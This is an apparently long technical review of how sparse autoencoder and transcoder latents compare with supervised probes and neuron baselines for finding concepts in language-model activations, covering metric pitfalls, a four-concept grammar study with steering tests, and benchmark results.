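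Squires and Ravikumar give a more general reason why a method without labels may miss the intended concept. Suppose an activation takes only two values, u and v, equally often. There could be two equally common concepts, each of which always produces its own value. Or one concept could be present three-quarters of the time and produce u in two-thirds of those cases and v in the rest, while the other concept always produces v. Both explanations predict u half the time, since 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, so they can't be distinguished without labels, however much data there is. A supervised probe therefore has an advantage unrelated to how well either method uses the activations.

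### Three references and a floor

CCS was compared with a dense probe, but studies of sparse autoencoders also use sparse probes on either neurons or latents as references, and these measure different things.

| Reference | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Dense probe on the raw activations | whether a linear classifier can read the concept from this layer |
| k-sparse probe on the raw neurons | how well a few of the network's own units predict the concept |
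| k-sparse probe on the latents | how well a few latents predict the concept together |
| The same sparse probe on random or untrained features | how high a score is possible without learning useful features |

The last row is a floor, and the scores are most informative when read together. Suppose the dense probe has an AUROC of 0.99, the best latent 0.70 and the best ten latents 0.98. Then both the activations and the latents contain the concept, but the autoencoder has split it across several latents. If the best single neuron scores 0.90, the autoencoder has made the concept harder to find in a single unit. If the best of many random features scores 0.68, a latent's score of 0.70 is hardly any evidence that it represents the concept.

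Only the probe on latents is guaranteed to give a bound, because a probe on ten latents can assign zero weight to nine of them. The guarantee holds only for the training loss, and only when the latents are chosen optimally.

### When latents beat a dense probe

An autoencoder computes its latents from the activation vector, so the latents contain no more information about a concept than the vector does. But a linear probe can use only some of the information in a vector, and the latents may hold the information in a form that is easier for a probe to use.

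Suppose two neurons, a₁ and a₂, are each 0 or 1, all four combinations are equally common, and the concept z is present when exactly one neuron is 1. Logicians call this exclusive or, or XOR. An autoencoder could have the latents

f₁ = ReLU(a₁ − a₂), f₂ = ReLU(a₂ − a₁), f₃ = ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1).

| a₁ | a₂ | z | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
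| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every weighted sum of the two neurons has zero correlation with the concept and an AUROC of 0.5. The best cut-off on such a sum classifies three of the four combinations correctly. But f₁ + f₂ equals z, so a linear probe on these two latents classifies all four correctly. An autoencoder's training objective favors these latents because they reconstruct every vector exactly with at most one latent active at a time.

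Even without XOR, the score of a dense probe on the raw activations does not bound the score of a dense probe on the latents. If the autoencoder reconstructs the activations x exactly from the latents f, then x = W_dec f + b_dec. Any weighted sum of the activations is then also a weighted sum of the latents plus a constant, so the probe on the latents can do at least as well. Real autoencoders lose some of the activation vector, so the probe on the raw activations may do better.

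The dense probe's score limits what a single ReLU latent can score if the metric uses a cut-off. Applying a cut-off to such a latent is equivalent to applying one to a weighted sum of the activations, so the result is a linear classifier and cannot have a higher accuracy or F1 than the best linear classifier on the same activations. In the XOR example, f₁ alone classifies three of the four combinations correctly, which a linear probe can match, but its correlation of 0.58 and AUROC of 0.75 are higher than any linear probe can achieve. In a Top-K autoencoder, even the limit on accuracy can fail, because whether a latent is active also depends on the other latents.

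### Correlation

Correlation favours latents over probes even when the concept is easy to read. Suppose a probe gives four sentences the logits −3, −1, 1 and 1, and only the last two sentences are in the past tense. The probe separates the classes perfectly, but the correlation between logit and label is 0.905 because the two negative examples have different logits. Setting the negative logits to zero raises the correlation to 1.

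A ReLU latent that uses the same direction as the probe would therefore score higher without classifying any sentence differently. This affects any study that correlates a probe's logit with the labels, as Mueller and colleagues do, and compares the result with the scores of ReLU latents. Correlating the probability p instead of the logit reduces the probe's disadvantage, and gives a correlation of 0.96 here. A fairer comparison would apply the same rectification to the logit.

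A logistic probe does not maximise correlation even among linear readouts. Here is an example with two neurons, A and B:

| | A | B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Past tense | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Not past | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Not past | −3 | −2 | −1 |

A − B has a correlation of 1 with tense and A alone has 0.89, but a logistic probe with a very small L2 penalty puts nearly all its weight on A. Both readouts classify every sentence correctly, but A leaves a wider gap between the classes for weights of the same L2 norm. Logistic regression lowers its loss by widening this gap and does not account for the spread within each class, which lowers the correlation. Least squares would produce A − B, because it always finds the linear readout with the highest correlation on the training data. It is therefore the better reference when correlation is the metric.

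### Too few labels or a different test set

The limit on accuracy and F1 applies to the best possible linear classifier, and a trained probe may score well below that limit. Suppose a concept is present in half the examples and shifts an activation vector of width 2,304 by a distance of 4 in some direction. Each coordinate has independent normal noise with standard deviation 1. A probe along that direction has an AUROC of 0.998.

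The experimenter has to estimate that direction from labelled examples, for instance by subtracting one class's average activation vector from the other's. Small errors in the 2,304 coordinates add up. With 200 examples, the squared length of the error is about 46, compared with 16 for the true shift, and the AUROC on new examples is about 0.92. With 1,000 examples, the AUROC is about 0.99.

An autoencoder may learn the same direction from millions of unlabelled activations. The experimenter then needs the 200 labels only to pick out the right latent, which is much easier than estimating 2,304 weights. The latent can therefore score above the supervised "ceiling", though a probe with enough labels would match it.

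A difference between the training and test data can have the same effect. If tense and sentiment agree in 95 per cent of the training sentences, a probe can be right 95 per cent of the time by reading sentiment alone. It would be right only half the time on test sentences where the two are unrelated, while a latent that tracked only tense would be unaffected. Mueller and colleagues found that their probes performed worse when trained on strongly correlated concepts. However, an experimenter who uses the same misleading labels to choose a latent may pick one that tracks sentiment.

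### Why k neurons do not bound k latents

Unlike a probe on one neuron, a probe on one latent may draw on thousands of neurons, because the latent's encoder can put weight on every coordinate of the activation vector. If the shift in the last example spreads evenly over the 2,304 coordinates, each one moves by only 4/√2,304, or 0.083. A probe on one coordinate then has an AUROC of 0.52 and a probe on ten has 0.57, while a probe on a single latent aligned with the shift has 0.998.

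Theory predicts this kind of spread in the residual stream, so a neuron baseline there is weak by construction. A latent that beats it mainly shows that the concept does not lie along one coordinate. Units just after an MLP's nonlinearity are a fairer test.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that earlier research had made neurons look worse by choosing the wrong ones. They looked for circuits, small sets of units that are enough to produce a behaviour when all other units stay at their average activations. The behaviour was choosing the right verb form, such as "likes" rather than "like" after "the athlete that the manager". Earlier studies had built circuits from the coordinates of the MLP's output, after the matrix that maps back to the width of the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits built from the neurons before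 that matrix were about a hundred times smaller than those built from the output coordinates.

With a better method of ranking units by their effect, around 200 of these neurons reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly, and the neurons were about as good a basis for circuits as autoencoder latents. The experiment measured effects on the model's output, so it does not show that a sparse probe would do equally well on neurons and latents. But it is a good reason not to use MLP outputs or the residual stream as the only neuron baseline.

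### MLP neurons and latents

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) made the comparison with sparse probes in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing one vector. They tested nine combinations of model and transcoder on 113 classification tasks, including sentiment, programming languages and facts. For each task, they selected units by mean difference and reported the AUROC at the best layer. The table gives the averages for three combinations.

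| | Neurons, k = 1 | Latents, k = 1 | Neurons, k = 16 | Latents, k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (smaller transcoder) | 0.883 | 0.843 | 0.925 | 0.911 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.877 | 0.849 | 0.919 | 0.907 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.872 | 0.802 | 0.913 | 0.882 |

The neurons had a higher average score than the transcoders in all nine combinations, at every k tested. Choosing the layer on the test data inflates both sets of scores, but it is unlikely to explain the neurons' lead, since there were generally more transcoder units to choose from.

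Shabalin and Piotrowski counted each neuron as two units, one for positive activations and one for negative ones. In these models, a neuron's activation is the product of two terms and can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two signs respond to different directions in the input. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 for months, −3 for legal terms and 0 otherwise, with each case equally common. The whole neuron has a correlation of 0.87 with months, while its positive half has a correlation of 1. Latents already benefit from rectification, and the split gives neurons the same benefit.

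In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) found a small difference in the other direction. In a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, sparse probes were right 84.6 per cent of the time on autoencoder latents and 82.7 per cent on MLP neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 87.9 and 87.6 per cent. Keeping only the ten largest neuron activations for each input lowered the neurons' scores to 76.8 and 83.2 per cent, so a study that keeps too few activations can make neurons look worse than they are. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend keeping about 64.

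The two studies use different dictionaries, tasks and layers, so it is hard to say why neurons do better in one and latents in the other. Together, they suggest that latents have no large, general advantage over MLP neurons for labelled concepts.

One reason may be that many latents are close copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski called a latent a neuron feature if its read and write directions both closely match those of one neuron. In one transcoder two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, neuron features made up 8.9 per cent of the latents but 63.8 per cent of the activations. They tended to be active on only some of the inputs that activated the matching neuron, and the median neuron feature was active about a third as often as its neuron.

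Latents did better than neurons on pairs of words. Shabalin and Piotrowski built 1,500 tests like the "social security" one and ran them on the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. Depending on the layer, the average AUROC was 0.85 to 0.89 for a single neuron and 0.96 to 0.99 for a single latent. With eight neurons, it was at least 0.98. But the text that most strongly activated the best single unit for each pair contained that pair for 75.6 per cent of the latents and none of the neurons.

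In Qwen 3 4B, two kinds of transcoder had similar AUROCs, but they differed in how often the example that activated a chosen latent most strongly contained the right pair. It did so for 21.7 per cent of the chosen latents in one kind and 2.6 per cent in the other. A high supervised score does not guarantee that a unit responds specifically to the concept, as the Pythia neurons for "social security" also show.

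### How high the floor is

A floor matters because using labels to pick the best of many units raises the score even if the units are random. In the earlier example with a width of 2,304, the best of 73,728 random directions has an AUROC of about 0.60, higher than any single coordinate's 0.52. For the floor to be fair, the probe must therefore have as many candidate units as the dictionary it is compared with.

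Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders of this size on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B while restricting what they could learn. One version kept its decoder fixed at random values, and another kept its encoder fixed. A third let each decoder direction move, but required it to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These baselines scored 0.69 on sparse probing, and fully trained autoencoders scored 0.72. The third restriction is loose, since a cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, but most of a trained autoencoder's score evidently doesn't depend on learning its directions freely.

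A randomly initialised transformer provides a different floor, which tests whether the language model's own training helps, whereas random features of a trained network test whether the dictionary's training does. Ye and colleagues' probes were 79.8 per cent accurate on an untrained Gemma 2 2B and 83.7 per cent on an untrained Llama 3.1 8B. Probes on the trained models' neurons scored about 3 and 4 percentage points higher, respectively, and those on autoencoder latents about 5 and 4 points higher. Much of the information the probes need is probably available from the input words, which even random layers pass on.

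*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) makes a similar point about automated interpretability scores for latents. A score of 0.85 under a ceiling of 0.95 can look like near-complete success without a floor for comparison, even if an untrained network would have scored 0.80.

### When "ceiling" is a fair word

A labelled probe's score is a reasonable ceiling for an unsupervised method under these conditions:

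- The probe reads the same activations, at the same layer and tokens, as the unsupervised method.
- The probe can represent any readout that the method could produce. A dense linear probe meets this condition for one ReLU latent with a cut-off, but not for several latents or for a Top-K latent.
- The probe's training suits the metric. Least squares suits correlation, for example, and the experimenter should rectify the probe's output if the latents are rectified.
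- There are enough labels that adding more no longer raises the score.
- The test data resemble the training data.

The unsupervised method must also be tuned without concept labels. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) chose the size and sparsity of their autoencoder by how well it reconstructed activations, without using concept labels. They then used separate sets of particle events to find promising latents and to test them. Experimenters who instead train many autoencoders and keep the one whose latents best match the labels are comparing two supervised methods.

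A k-sparse probe on neurons does not meet these conditions as a reference for latents, even with unlimited labels, because one latent can depend on more neurons than the probe can use. "Baseline" is a better term for it. In *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) more cautiously call concepts learned with labels "partial anchors" for judging an autoencoder. They argue that supervised and unsupervised methods both choose directions in the same activation space and differ only in how they choose them.

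A supervised score also sets a ceiling only for concepts that someone has named. *Position* notes that the unfavourable results for sparse autoencoders come from tasks that specify the concept in advance.

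## A test with four known concepts

It is hard to tell on natural text how far an autoencoder falls short of a labelled probe, because some labels may be wrong and a latent that seems to track one concept may track another that usually accompanies it. Mueller and colleagues avoided both problems by generating sentences from a grammar, which supplied the labels and let them control how often two concepts occurred together. They released the study in December 2025 and published the final version at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2026.

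### Sentences with a built-in correlation

The grammar varies four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (past or present), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). Each value has its own yes-or-no label, for 11 labels in all. There are about 382,000 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences.

In the main experiments, the generator adds positive sentences to the science domain and leaves sentiment evenly distributed in the other three. If the four domains are equally common, a correlation of 0.1 between the science and positive labels means that 44 per cent of science sentences are positive, against 33 per cent of the rest. At a correlation of 0.5, 91 per cent of science sentences are positive. Even if every science sentence is positive, the correlation is only 0.58, so higher correlations also require fewer positive sentences in the other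 domains. At a correlation of 1, the two labels are identical.

The test sentences have no such correlation, so they expose a unit that tracks the wrong concept. Suppose the training correlation is 0.5 and a latent tracks positive sentiment perfectly. On the training sentences, that latent correlates at 0.5 with the science label and may well score higher than a noisy latent that does respond to science, but on the test sentences its correlation with science is zero.

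### Probes and autoencoders

Mueller and colleagues took residual stream activations from a middle layer of each of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. To set a supervised ceiling, they trained a dense logistic probe for each label on equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Each probe was near-perfect on its own label and at chance on the labels of other concepts, so a linear readout can separate all four concepts at these layers.

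They trained three standard kinds of autoencoder on the same activations: ReLU, Top-K with 128 active latents per input, and SpADE. SpADE gives each latent a point in activation space and activates the latents whose points are closest to the current vector. A SpADE latent can therefore respond to a compact region, whereas a ReLU latent responds to everything on one side of a boundary. The comparison also included public autoencoders trained by other researchers on large amounts of natural text, a randomly initialised autoencoder, and single coordinates of the residual stream.

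The ReLU autoencoders in this study were hardly sparse. On Gemma, about half of their latents were active on a typical input, compared with 0.6 per cent for Top-K and 0.4 per cent for the public autoencoder. In return, they explained 98.7 per cent of the variance in the activations, while Top-K explained 78 per cent. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how ReLU autoencoders with a stronger sparsity penalty would perform.

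### Learning from differences

The fourth kind, the sparse shift autoencoder, learns from pairs of inputs. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) introduced it for pairs that differ in several unknown concepts but not in all of them. The autoencoder takes the difference Δ between the two activation vectors and computes

c = W_e(Δ − b_d) + b_e

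Δ̂ = W_d c + b_d.

Training minimises ‖Δ − Δ̂‖² while keeping the average of |c₁| + |c₂| + … below a fixed limit. There is no ReLU, so an entry of c can be positive for a change from present to past and negative for the reverse.

Suppose one pair of sentences differs in tense and sentiment, another only in tense, and a third only in sentiment. Separate latents for tense and sentiment can explain each pair with few changes. If one latent mixed the two concepts, a second latent would have to cancel the concept that did not change in the second and third pairs. The paper on the method proves that, under its assumptions, this preference for few changes is enough to recover the concepts without labels.

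Mueller and colleagues paired each sentence with another chosen at random. When the concepts are uncorrelated, a random pair differs in 2.4 of the four concepts on average, and one pair in eight differs in all four, so the pairs did not especially favour the method. But they trained these autoencoders on the final layer, because the theory applies best there, while the probes and all the other autoencoders used a middle layer. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison less clean. In pilot experiments, the other autoencoders tended to do worse on the final layer, so training them there would not have made the comparison fairer.

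### The mean correlation coefficient

The mean correlation coefficient uses the best-matching unit for each label z. Mueller and colleagues choose that unit on the training sentences,

j*(z) = the j that maximises |ρ_train(f_j, z)|,

and measure its correlation with z on the test sentences. They average the results over the values of each concept, then over the four concepts:

mean correlation coefficient = ¼ Σ_concepts [average over values z of ρ_test(f_j*(z), z)].

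If the averages are 0.9 for tense, 0.8 for voice, 0.6 for sentiment and 0.5 for domain, the result is 0.70. Averaging all 11 labels directly would give 0.65, because domain has four labels and tense only two. For a probe, the logit replaces the unit's activation.

The probes scored far higher than any autoencoder on both models. As the earlier examples showed, correlation tends to favour a rectified latent over a raw logit, so the choice of metric cannot explain the probes' lead. Mueller and colleagues conclude that anyone who already knows which concepts to look for should use a supervised method.

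Sparse shift autoencoders did best among the methods without labels. Top-K also did fairly well, except on positive sentiment. The public autoencoders, trained on natural text, did about as well as the best standard ones trained on the grammar's sentences. Mueller and colleagues had expected training on the grammar to isolate the four concepts more easily, since little else varies in its sentences. The shift autoencoders beat the public ones on Pythia but not on Gemma. A large and varied training text therefore seems to work about as well as one built around the concepts of interest.

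### Stronger correlations

The probes' and SpADE's scores stayed fairly steady until the training correlation reached 0.5, then began to fall. When Mueller and colleagues correlated the past tense with the passive voice instead, the probes still did best by far, but their scores dropped sharply at correlations of 0.9 and above.

A small model shows why a probe can tolerate a moderate correlation but not a very strong one. Let S and P stand for science and positive sentiment, each with a variance of one and a training correlation of ρ. The activations contain a noisy reading of each, x₁ = S + noise and x₂ = P + noise, and both noises have a variance of 0.25. A least-squares probe for S gives x₂ a weight of

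0.25ρ / (1.25 − ρ²)

relative to its weight on x₁. The sentiment reading helps on the training data, because it says something about science that the noisy science reading may have missed. On test data where the two concepts are unrelated, it only adds noise.

| Training correlation | Weight on x₂ relative to x₁ | Correlation with S on test data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
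| 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

More training sentences would not help, since these weights are already the best ones for the training distribution. At a correlation of 1, the labels do not determine which of the two readings the probe should use. Mueller and colleagues point out that a few examples that break the correlation are enough in principle to separate the concepts. In practice, most methods got worse at correlations well below 1, when the training data still included such examples.

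Only the sparse shift autoencoders' scores stayed level until the correlation reached 1, as their theory predicts. This is the best evidence in the study that a method without labels can be less affected by a misleading training set than a probe. The evidence would be stronger if the probes had also used the final layer, because that layer may simply separate the two concepts more cleanly.

In the second experiment, the public autoencoders were much better at finding the past tense than those trained on the grammar, especially on Gemma. Natural text contains no artificial link between tense and voice, but that can't fully explain the difference, because the shift autoencoders and Top-K also failed to match the public autoencoders.

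### One concept in many latents

The mean correlation coefficient can be low because each latent mixes several concepts or because each concept is divided among several latents. Mueller and colleagues distinguished these cases with the disentanglement and completeness scores, which use the weights of a classifier that predicts the concepts from all the latents.

Let M_ij be the importance of latent i for predicting concept j, scaled so that the importances for each concept add up to one. To score latent i, the experimenter divides its row by the row's total, which gives the shares P_ij, and computes

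D_i = 1 − H(P_i) / log K,

where H is the entropy and K is the number of concepts. D_i is 1 if the latent matters for one concept only and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. Disentanglement is the average of D_i, usually weighted by each latent's total importance. Completeness uses the columns instead:

C_j = 1 − H(M_j) / log m,

where M_j is the column for concept j and m is the number of latents. C_j is 1 if a single latent carries the concept and 0 if all the latents matter equally.

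| | Tense | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Latent 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Latent 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Latent 4 | 0 | 0 |

In this example disentanglement is 1, because no latent matters for both concepts. Completeness is 1 for sentiment but 1 − log 2 / log 4 = 0.5 for tense.

The logarithm makes completeness a lenient score for large autoencoders. With 4,096 latents, a concept divided evenly among ten of them still has a completeness of 0.72, and one divided evenly among 64 has a completeness of 0.5.

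Mueller and colleagues found high disentanglement and fairly low completeness for every kind of autoencoder. Informativeness (the accuracy of a probe on all the latents) and explicitness (which is high when a simple probe does as well as a more powerful one) were also high. The latents therefore retain the concepts in a form that a linear probe can recover, and most latents seem to respond to only one concept. The low correlations come mainly from concepts that are spread over many latents.

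Such splitting can greatly reduce a single latent's score. Suppose a third of the sentences are positive and ten latents each fire on a different tenth of those positive sentences, perhaps because each responds to different words. Each latent then has a correlation of only 0.26 with positive sentiment, although their sum has a correlation of 1.

### Sparse probes on the latents

To see how many latents a concept needs, Mueller and colleagues applied the two-stage L1 procedure, with an L2 penalty in the refit, to the latents and separately to the coordinates of the residual stream. They compared both sparse probes with a dense probe on the whole activation vector.

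On Gemma, the probes on Top-K, SpADE, sparse shift and public autoencoders levelled off at about k = 10, with most of the dense probe's score recovered. The probes on ReLU latents were still improving between k = 10 and k = 50, which is not surprising when half the latents are active at once. Probes on Top-K and sparse shift latents scored higher than probes on the same number of residual coordinates, but probes on ReLU latents did not.

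The residual coordinates did much better on Pythia than on Gemma. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because ten coordinates are a larger part of the smaller model's activation vector. Ten is about 2 per cent of the 512 coordinates in Pythia-70M and 0.4 per cent of the 2,304 in Gemma. Residual coordinates are a weak baseline, so the results show an advantage over an arbitrary set of axes, not over MLP neurons.

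Mueller and colleagues used L1 selection here because they cared most about small k, where it had beaten mean difference in their separate test on Pythia. Mean difference was generally ahead by k = 10, so it might have given slightly higher scores for the larger sets of latents.

The ranking of the autoencoders stayed much the same from k = 1 to k = 50. Comparing single latents is therefore enough to tell which kind of autoencoder recovers the concepts best, but measuring how much of a concept an autoencoder has captured is better done with a probe that uses about ten latents.

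### Steering one concept at a time

High disentanglement suggests that changing a latent should affect only one concept. Mueller and colleagues tested this by steering, or changing a latent's activation while the model runs. For each label, they took the latent most correlated with it and set that latent to five times its largest value on the training sentences. They then decoded the altered code and added back the part of the original activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so that reconstruction errors could not affect the result.

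Probes on the final layer measured the change in the logit of every label. Let S_ij be the absolute change in the logit of label j after steering the latent for label i. The study defines

selectivity of latent i = S_ii / Σ_j S_ij

independence of label i = S_ii / Σ_j S_ji,

where the sums cover only labels of other concepts. Selectivity is low if the latent for science also changes tense or sentiment. Independence is low if the latents for tense or sentiment also change science.

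For example, suppose steering the science latent changes the logit for science by 2 and each of the seven labels for voice, tense and sentiment by 1. Selectivity is then 2/7, or 0.29. A score of 1 means the latent changes its target as much as it changes all the unrelated labels together, and scores can be higher than 1.

The table gives the averages for two training correlations.

| | Correlation | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
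|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

Steering usually increased the target concept, but in every row the average latent changed the unrelated labels more in total than it changed its target. Mueller and colleagues had expected the opposite problem, that a single latent might fail to change its target because the concepts were split among many latents.

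The best latents did much better than the average. One sparse shift latent on Pythia had a selectivity of 1.29, and one label on Gemma had an independence of 1.67. So some concepts can be steered fairly cleanly, but a good score for one concept doesn't guarantee a good score for another.

The ranking by selectivity also differs from the ranking by correlation. Sparse shift autoencoders had the best mean correlation coefficient among the methods without labels, yet Top-K latents were more selective in all four comparisons. A stronger training correlation did not consistently make steering worse. As it increased, Top-K's selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53 on Pythia but rose from 0.45 to 0.67 on Gemma. Each average is based on only 11 labels, so some of these differences may be noise.

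One possible explanation is that the latents that detect a concept in the input are not the ones that control it in the output. Mueller and colleagues cite a study by Arad and colleagues that found the two groups to be nearly separate, so they repeated the test with latents chosen by gradient attribution. This method estimates a latent's contribution to the final probe's logit by multiplying the latent's activation by the slope of the logit with respect to that latent. Steering these latents had much larger effects, but selectivity and independence were slightly lower. The method selects latents with a large effect on the target and does not penalise effects on anything else.

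Some of the side effects may also come from the strength of the intervention, which was five times the largest activation in the training set and far outside the model's normal range. This part of the study scored only autoencoders, so it has no supervised ceiling and does not show whether steering along a supervised probe's direction would have been more selective.

### Predictable side effects

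Mueller and colleagues tested whether steering two latents together has effects that neither has alone. At five strengths, from 0.1 to 5 times the largest activation, they compared the change in a label's logit after steering both latents with the sum of the changes after steering each one separately. The sum predicted the joint effect almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98 to 1.00 for every autoencoder, model and correlation.

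Suppose steering the science latent raises the logit for science by 2, steering the sentiment latent raises it by 0.5, and steering both raises it by 2.5. The sentiment latent has an unwanted effect on the science logit, but that effect is the same whether or not the science latent is also steered. Mueller and colleagues call such latents disjoint and warn that disjoint latents need not be selective, so finding that two groups of units don't interact does not show that each controls only its own concept.

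For the sparse shift autoencoders, additivity probably follows algebraically, because they work on the final layer, where the probes also take their measurements. Steering adds a vector to the activations, and a linear probe's response to the sum of two vectors is the sum of its responses to each. Additivity is more informative for the other autoencoders, because their changes pass through several nonlinear layers before reaching the probe.

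### What generated text can show

Mueller and colleagues use a grammar to generate sentences with correct labels for several concepts, and a test set in which those concepts are unrelated. Natural text rarely has both. When a latent for science also changes tense, they can be confident that the labels aren't wrong. Failure under these easy conditions is also significant, because an autoencoder that can't isolate tense in short template sentences is unlikely to isolate it in a newspaper.

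The size of the gap between probes and autoencoders is harder to generalise. Each grammar rule draws on a limited list of words, so a probe can often recognise positive sentiment or the fantasy domain from a few familiar adjectives and nouns. Probes are much less likely to be near-perfect for concepts that depend on context. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that their sentences are far less varied than the text normally used to train and test autoencoders, and that four is a small number of concepts. All four are also categorical, so the study doesn't test properties that vary by degree. The researchers see their work as a way to learn why steering fails, and leave the question of how often it fails to larger benchmarks.

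*Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, which also used generated text, supports the same conclusion about steering. It trained autoencoders on models that had learned only artificial languages, including a simple English grammar. Interpretable latents often appeared, but the results depended heavily on the training settings, and latents that correlated with a feature of the input did not always affect the model's computation. Mueller and colleagues found a similar gap between correlation and effect in models trained on ordinary text, so training on artificial languages cannot be the only cause.

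### How far to trust the scores

In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) question whether metrics such as the mean correlation coefficient measure what researchers take them to measure. They reviewed 62 papers on learning causal or independent factors and found that 25 relied on this coefficient. Joshi, Sridhar and Reizinger worked on both this paper and the study with four concepts.

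They trained no networks. Instead, they generated known factors and built units from them by formula, so any misleading score had to come from the metric. One of their examples concerns correlated factors. Suppose one unit equals S + 0.5P and another equals 0.5S + P. Both mix the two concepts, and the correlation between the first unit and S is

(1 + 0.5ρ) / √(1.25 + ρ).

The mean correlation coefficient is 0.89 when S and P are unrelated and 0.99 when their correlation is 0.9, so the same units look almost perfectly separated in the second case. In the simulations, it rose as high as 0.97 for thoroughly mixed units.

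Mueller and colleagues avoid this problem by computing the final correlations on test sentences in which the concepts are uncorrelated, where a latent gets no advantage from mixing science with sentiment. If they had tested on sentences whose concepts were as correlated as in the training set, the scores might have risen with the correlation instead of falling.

High scores can also arise by chance. If m units contain pure noise, the best of them typically has a correlation of around √(2 log m / n) with a given label over n examples. In one simulation with half as many units as examples, Joshi and colleagues obtained a mean correlation coefficient of 0.83 from noise. They advise against trusting the metric when m/n is above 0.1.

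This rule is too strict for large samples. The formula contains m only inside a logarithm, so the ratio m/n does not determine the result. Joshi and colleagues calculate values from it that correspond to ten units, so a ratio of one half means only 20 examples. With 5,000 noise units and 1,007 examples, the ratio is about 5, but the largest chance correlation is only about 0.12. Mueller and colleagues avoid even this small effect by choosing the latents on the training sentences and scoring them on others.

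The criticism of disentanglement scores is more serious for the four-concept study. Joshi and colleagues built units that each mixed all the factors, so a good metric should have given them a low score regardless of their number. Yet disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 units per factor to about 0.80 with ten. The standard autoencoders in the four-concept study have thousands of latents for four concepts, far beyond the range of this simulation. Their high disentanglement is therefore weak evidence that each latent responds to one concept. If many latents do not, the poor selectivity in the steering test is less surprising.

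The mean correlation coefficient can also be too low. Joshi and colleagues divided each factor among several units, so that the group was enough to recover it but no single unit was. The coefficient fell from about 0.85 with two units per factor to about 0.65 with ten, even though no information had been lost. The same effect occurs when concepts are split among latents.

For correlated factors, Joshi and colleagues prefer R², the share of a factor's variance that a linear regression on all the units explains. In their tests, it was insensitive to correlation and gave noise a score near zero. But R² does not show whether each unit represents one factor or a mixture, because a regression can undo the mixing. For representations with more units than factors, they therefore recommend several metrics, along with scores for an equal number of random units. Mueller and colleagues included a random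 autoencoder as a baseline for the mean correlation coefficient, and the disentanglement score needs the same comparison.

Joshi and colleagues did not test discrete factors or trained encoders, so their exact figures need not apply to yes-or-no labels and real autoencoders.

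## How far unsupervised methods fall short on larger benchmarks

Testing only four concepts in short template sentences is narrow. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks to test whether autoencoder latents help in building probes. The tasks include identifying whether a headline appeared on a front page, which sport an athlete plays, and whether a message is spam. Thirty of the tasks, including those for "social security" and the other compound words, come from Gurnee and colleagues.

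### Latents as inputs to a probe

The experimenters ran each text through the language model Gemma 2 9B and kept the activation vector for the last token at layer 20. For comparison, they trained five kinds of classifier on the raw vectors: logistic regression with an L2 penalty, logistic regression on the directions of greatest variance, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. They tried ten settings of each and used validation data to choose between them.

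They also passed the same vectors through public autoencoders with about 16,000, 131,000 or one million latents. They ranked the latents by mean difference on the training examples, kept the top 16 or 128, and trained a logistic probe with an L1 penalty on those. This is also a two-stage supervised probe, but it uses latents instead of neurons and applies the L1 penalty in the second stage instead of the first. Because they used labels both to pick the latents and to set their weights, the experiment tests whether latents are better inputs for a labelled probe than the raw coordinates, not whether an autoencoder can find a concept unaided.

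There was some reason to expect unsupervised methods to outperform supervised probes, since a latent already aligned with a concept can beat a dense probe trained on few labels. Kantamneni and colleagues expected this advantage mainly when labels were scarce or unreliable.

They measured the benefit by comparing a toolkit of the five baselines with one that also included the probes on latents. For each task, they chose the method in each toolkit with the best validation AUROC and recorded its test AUROC. An extra method therefore helps only if validation scores are a reliable guide to when to use it. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on both validation and test data, while a probe on latents scores 0.91 on validation data and 0.89 on test data. Adding the probe to the toolkit would then lower the test score from 0.90 to 0.89.

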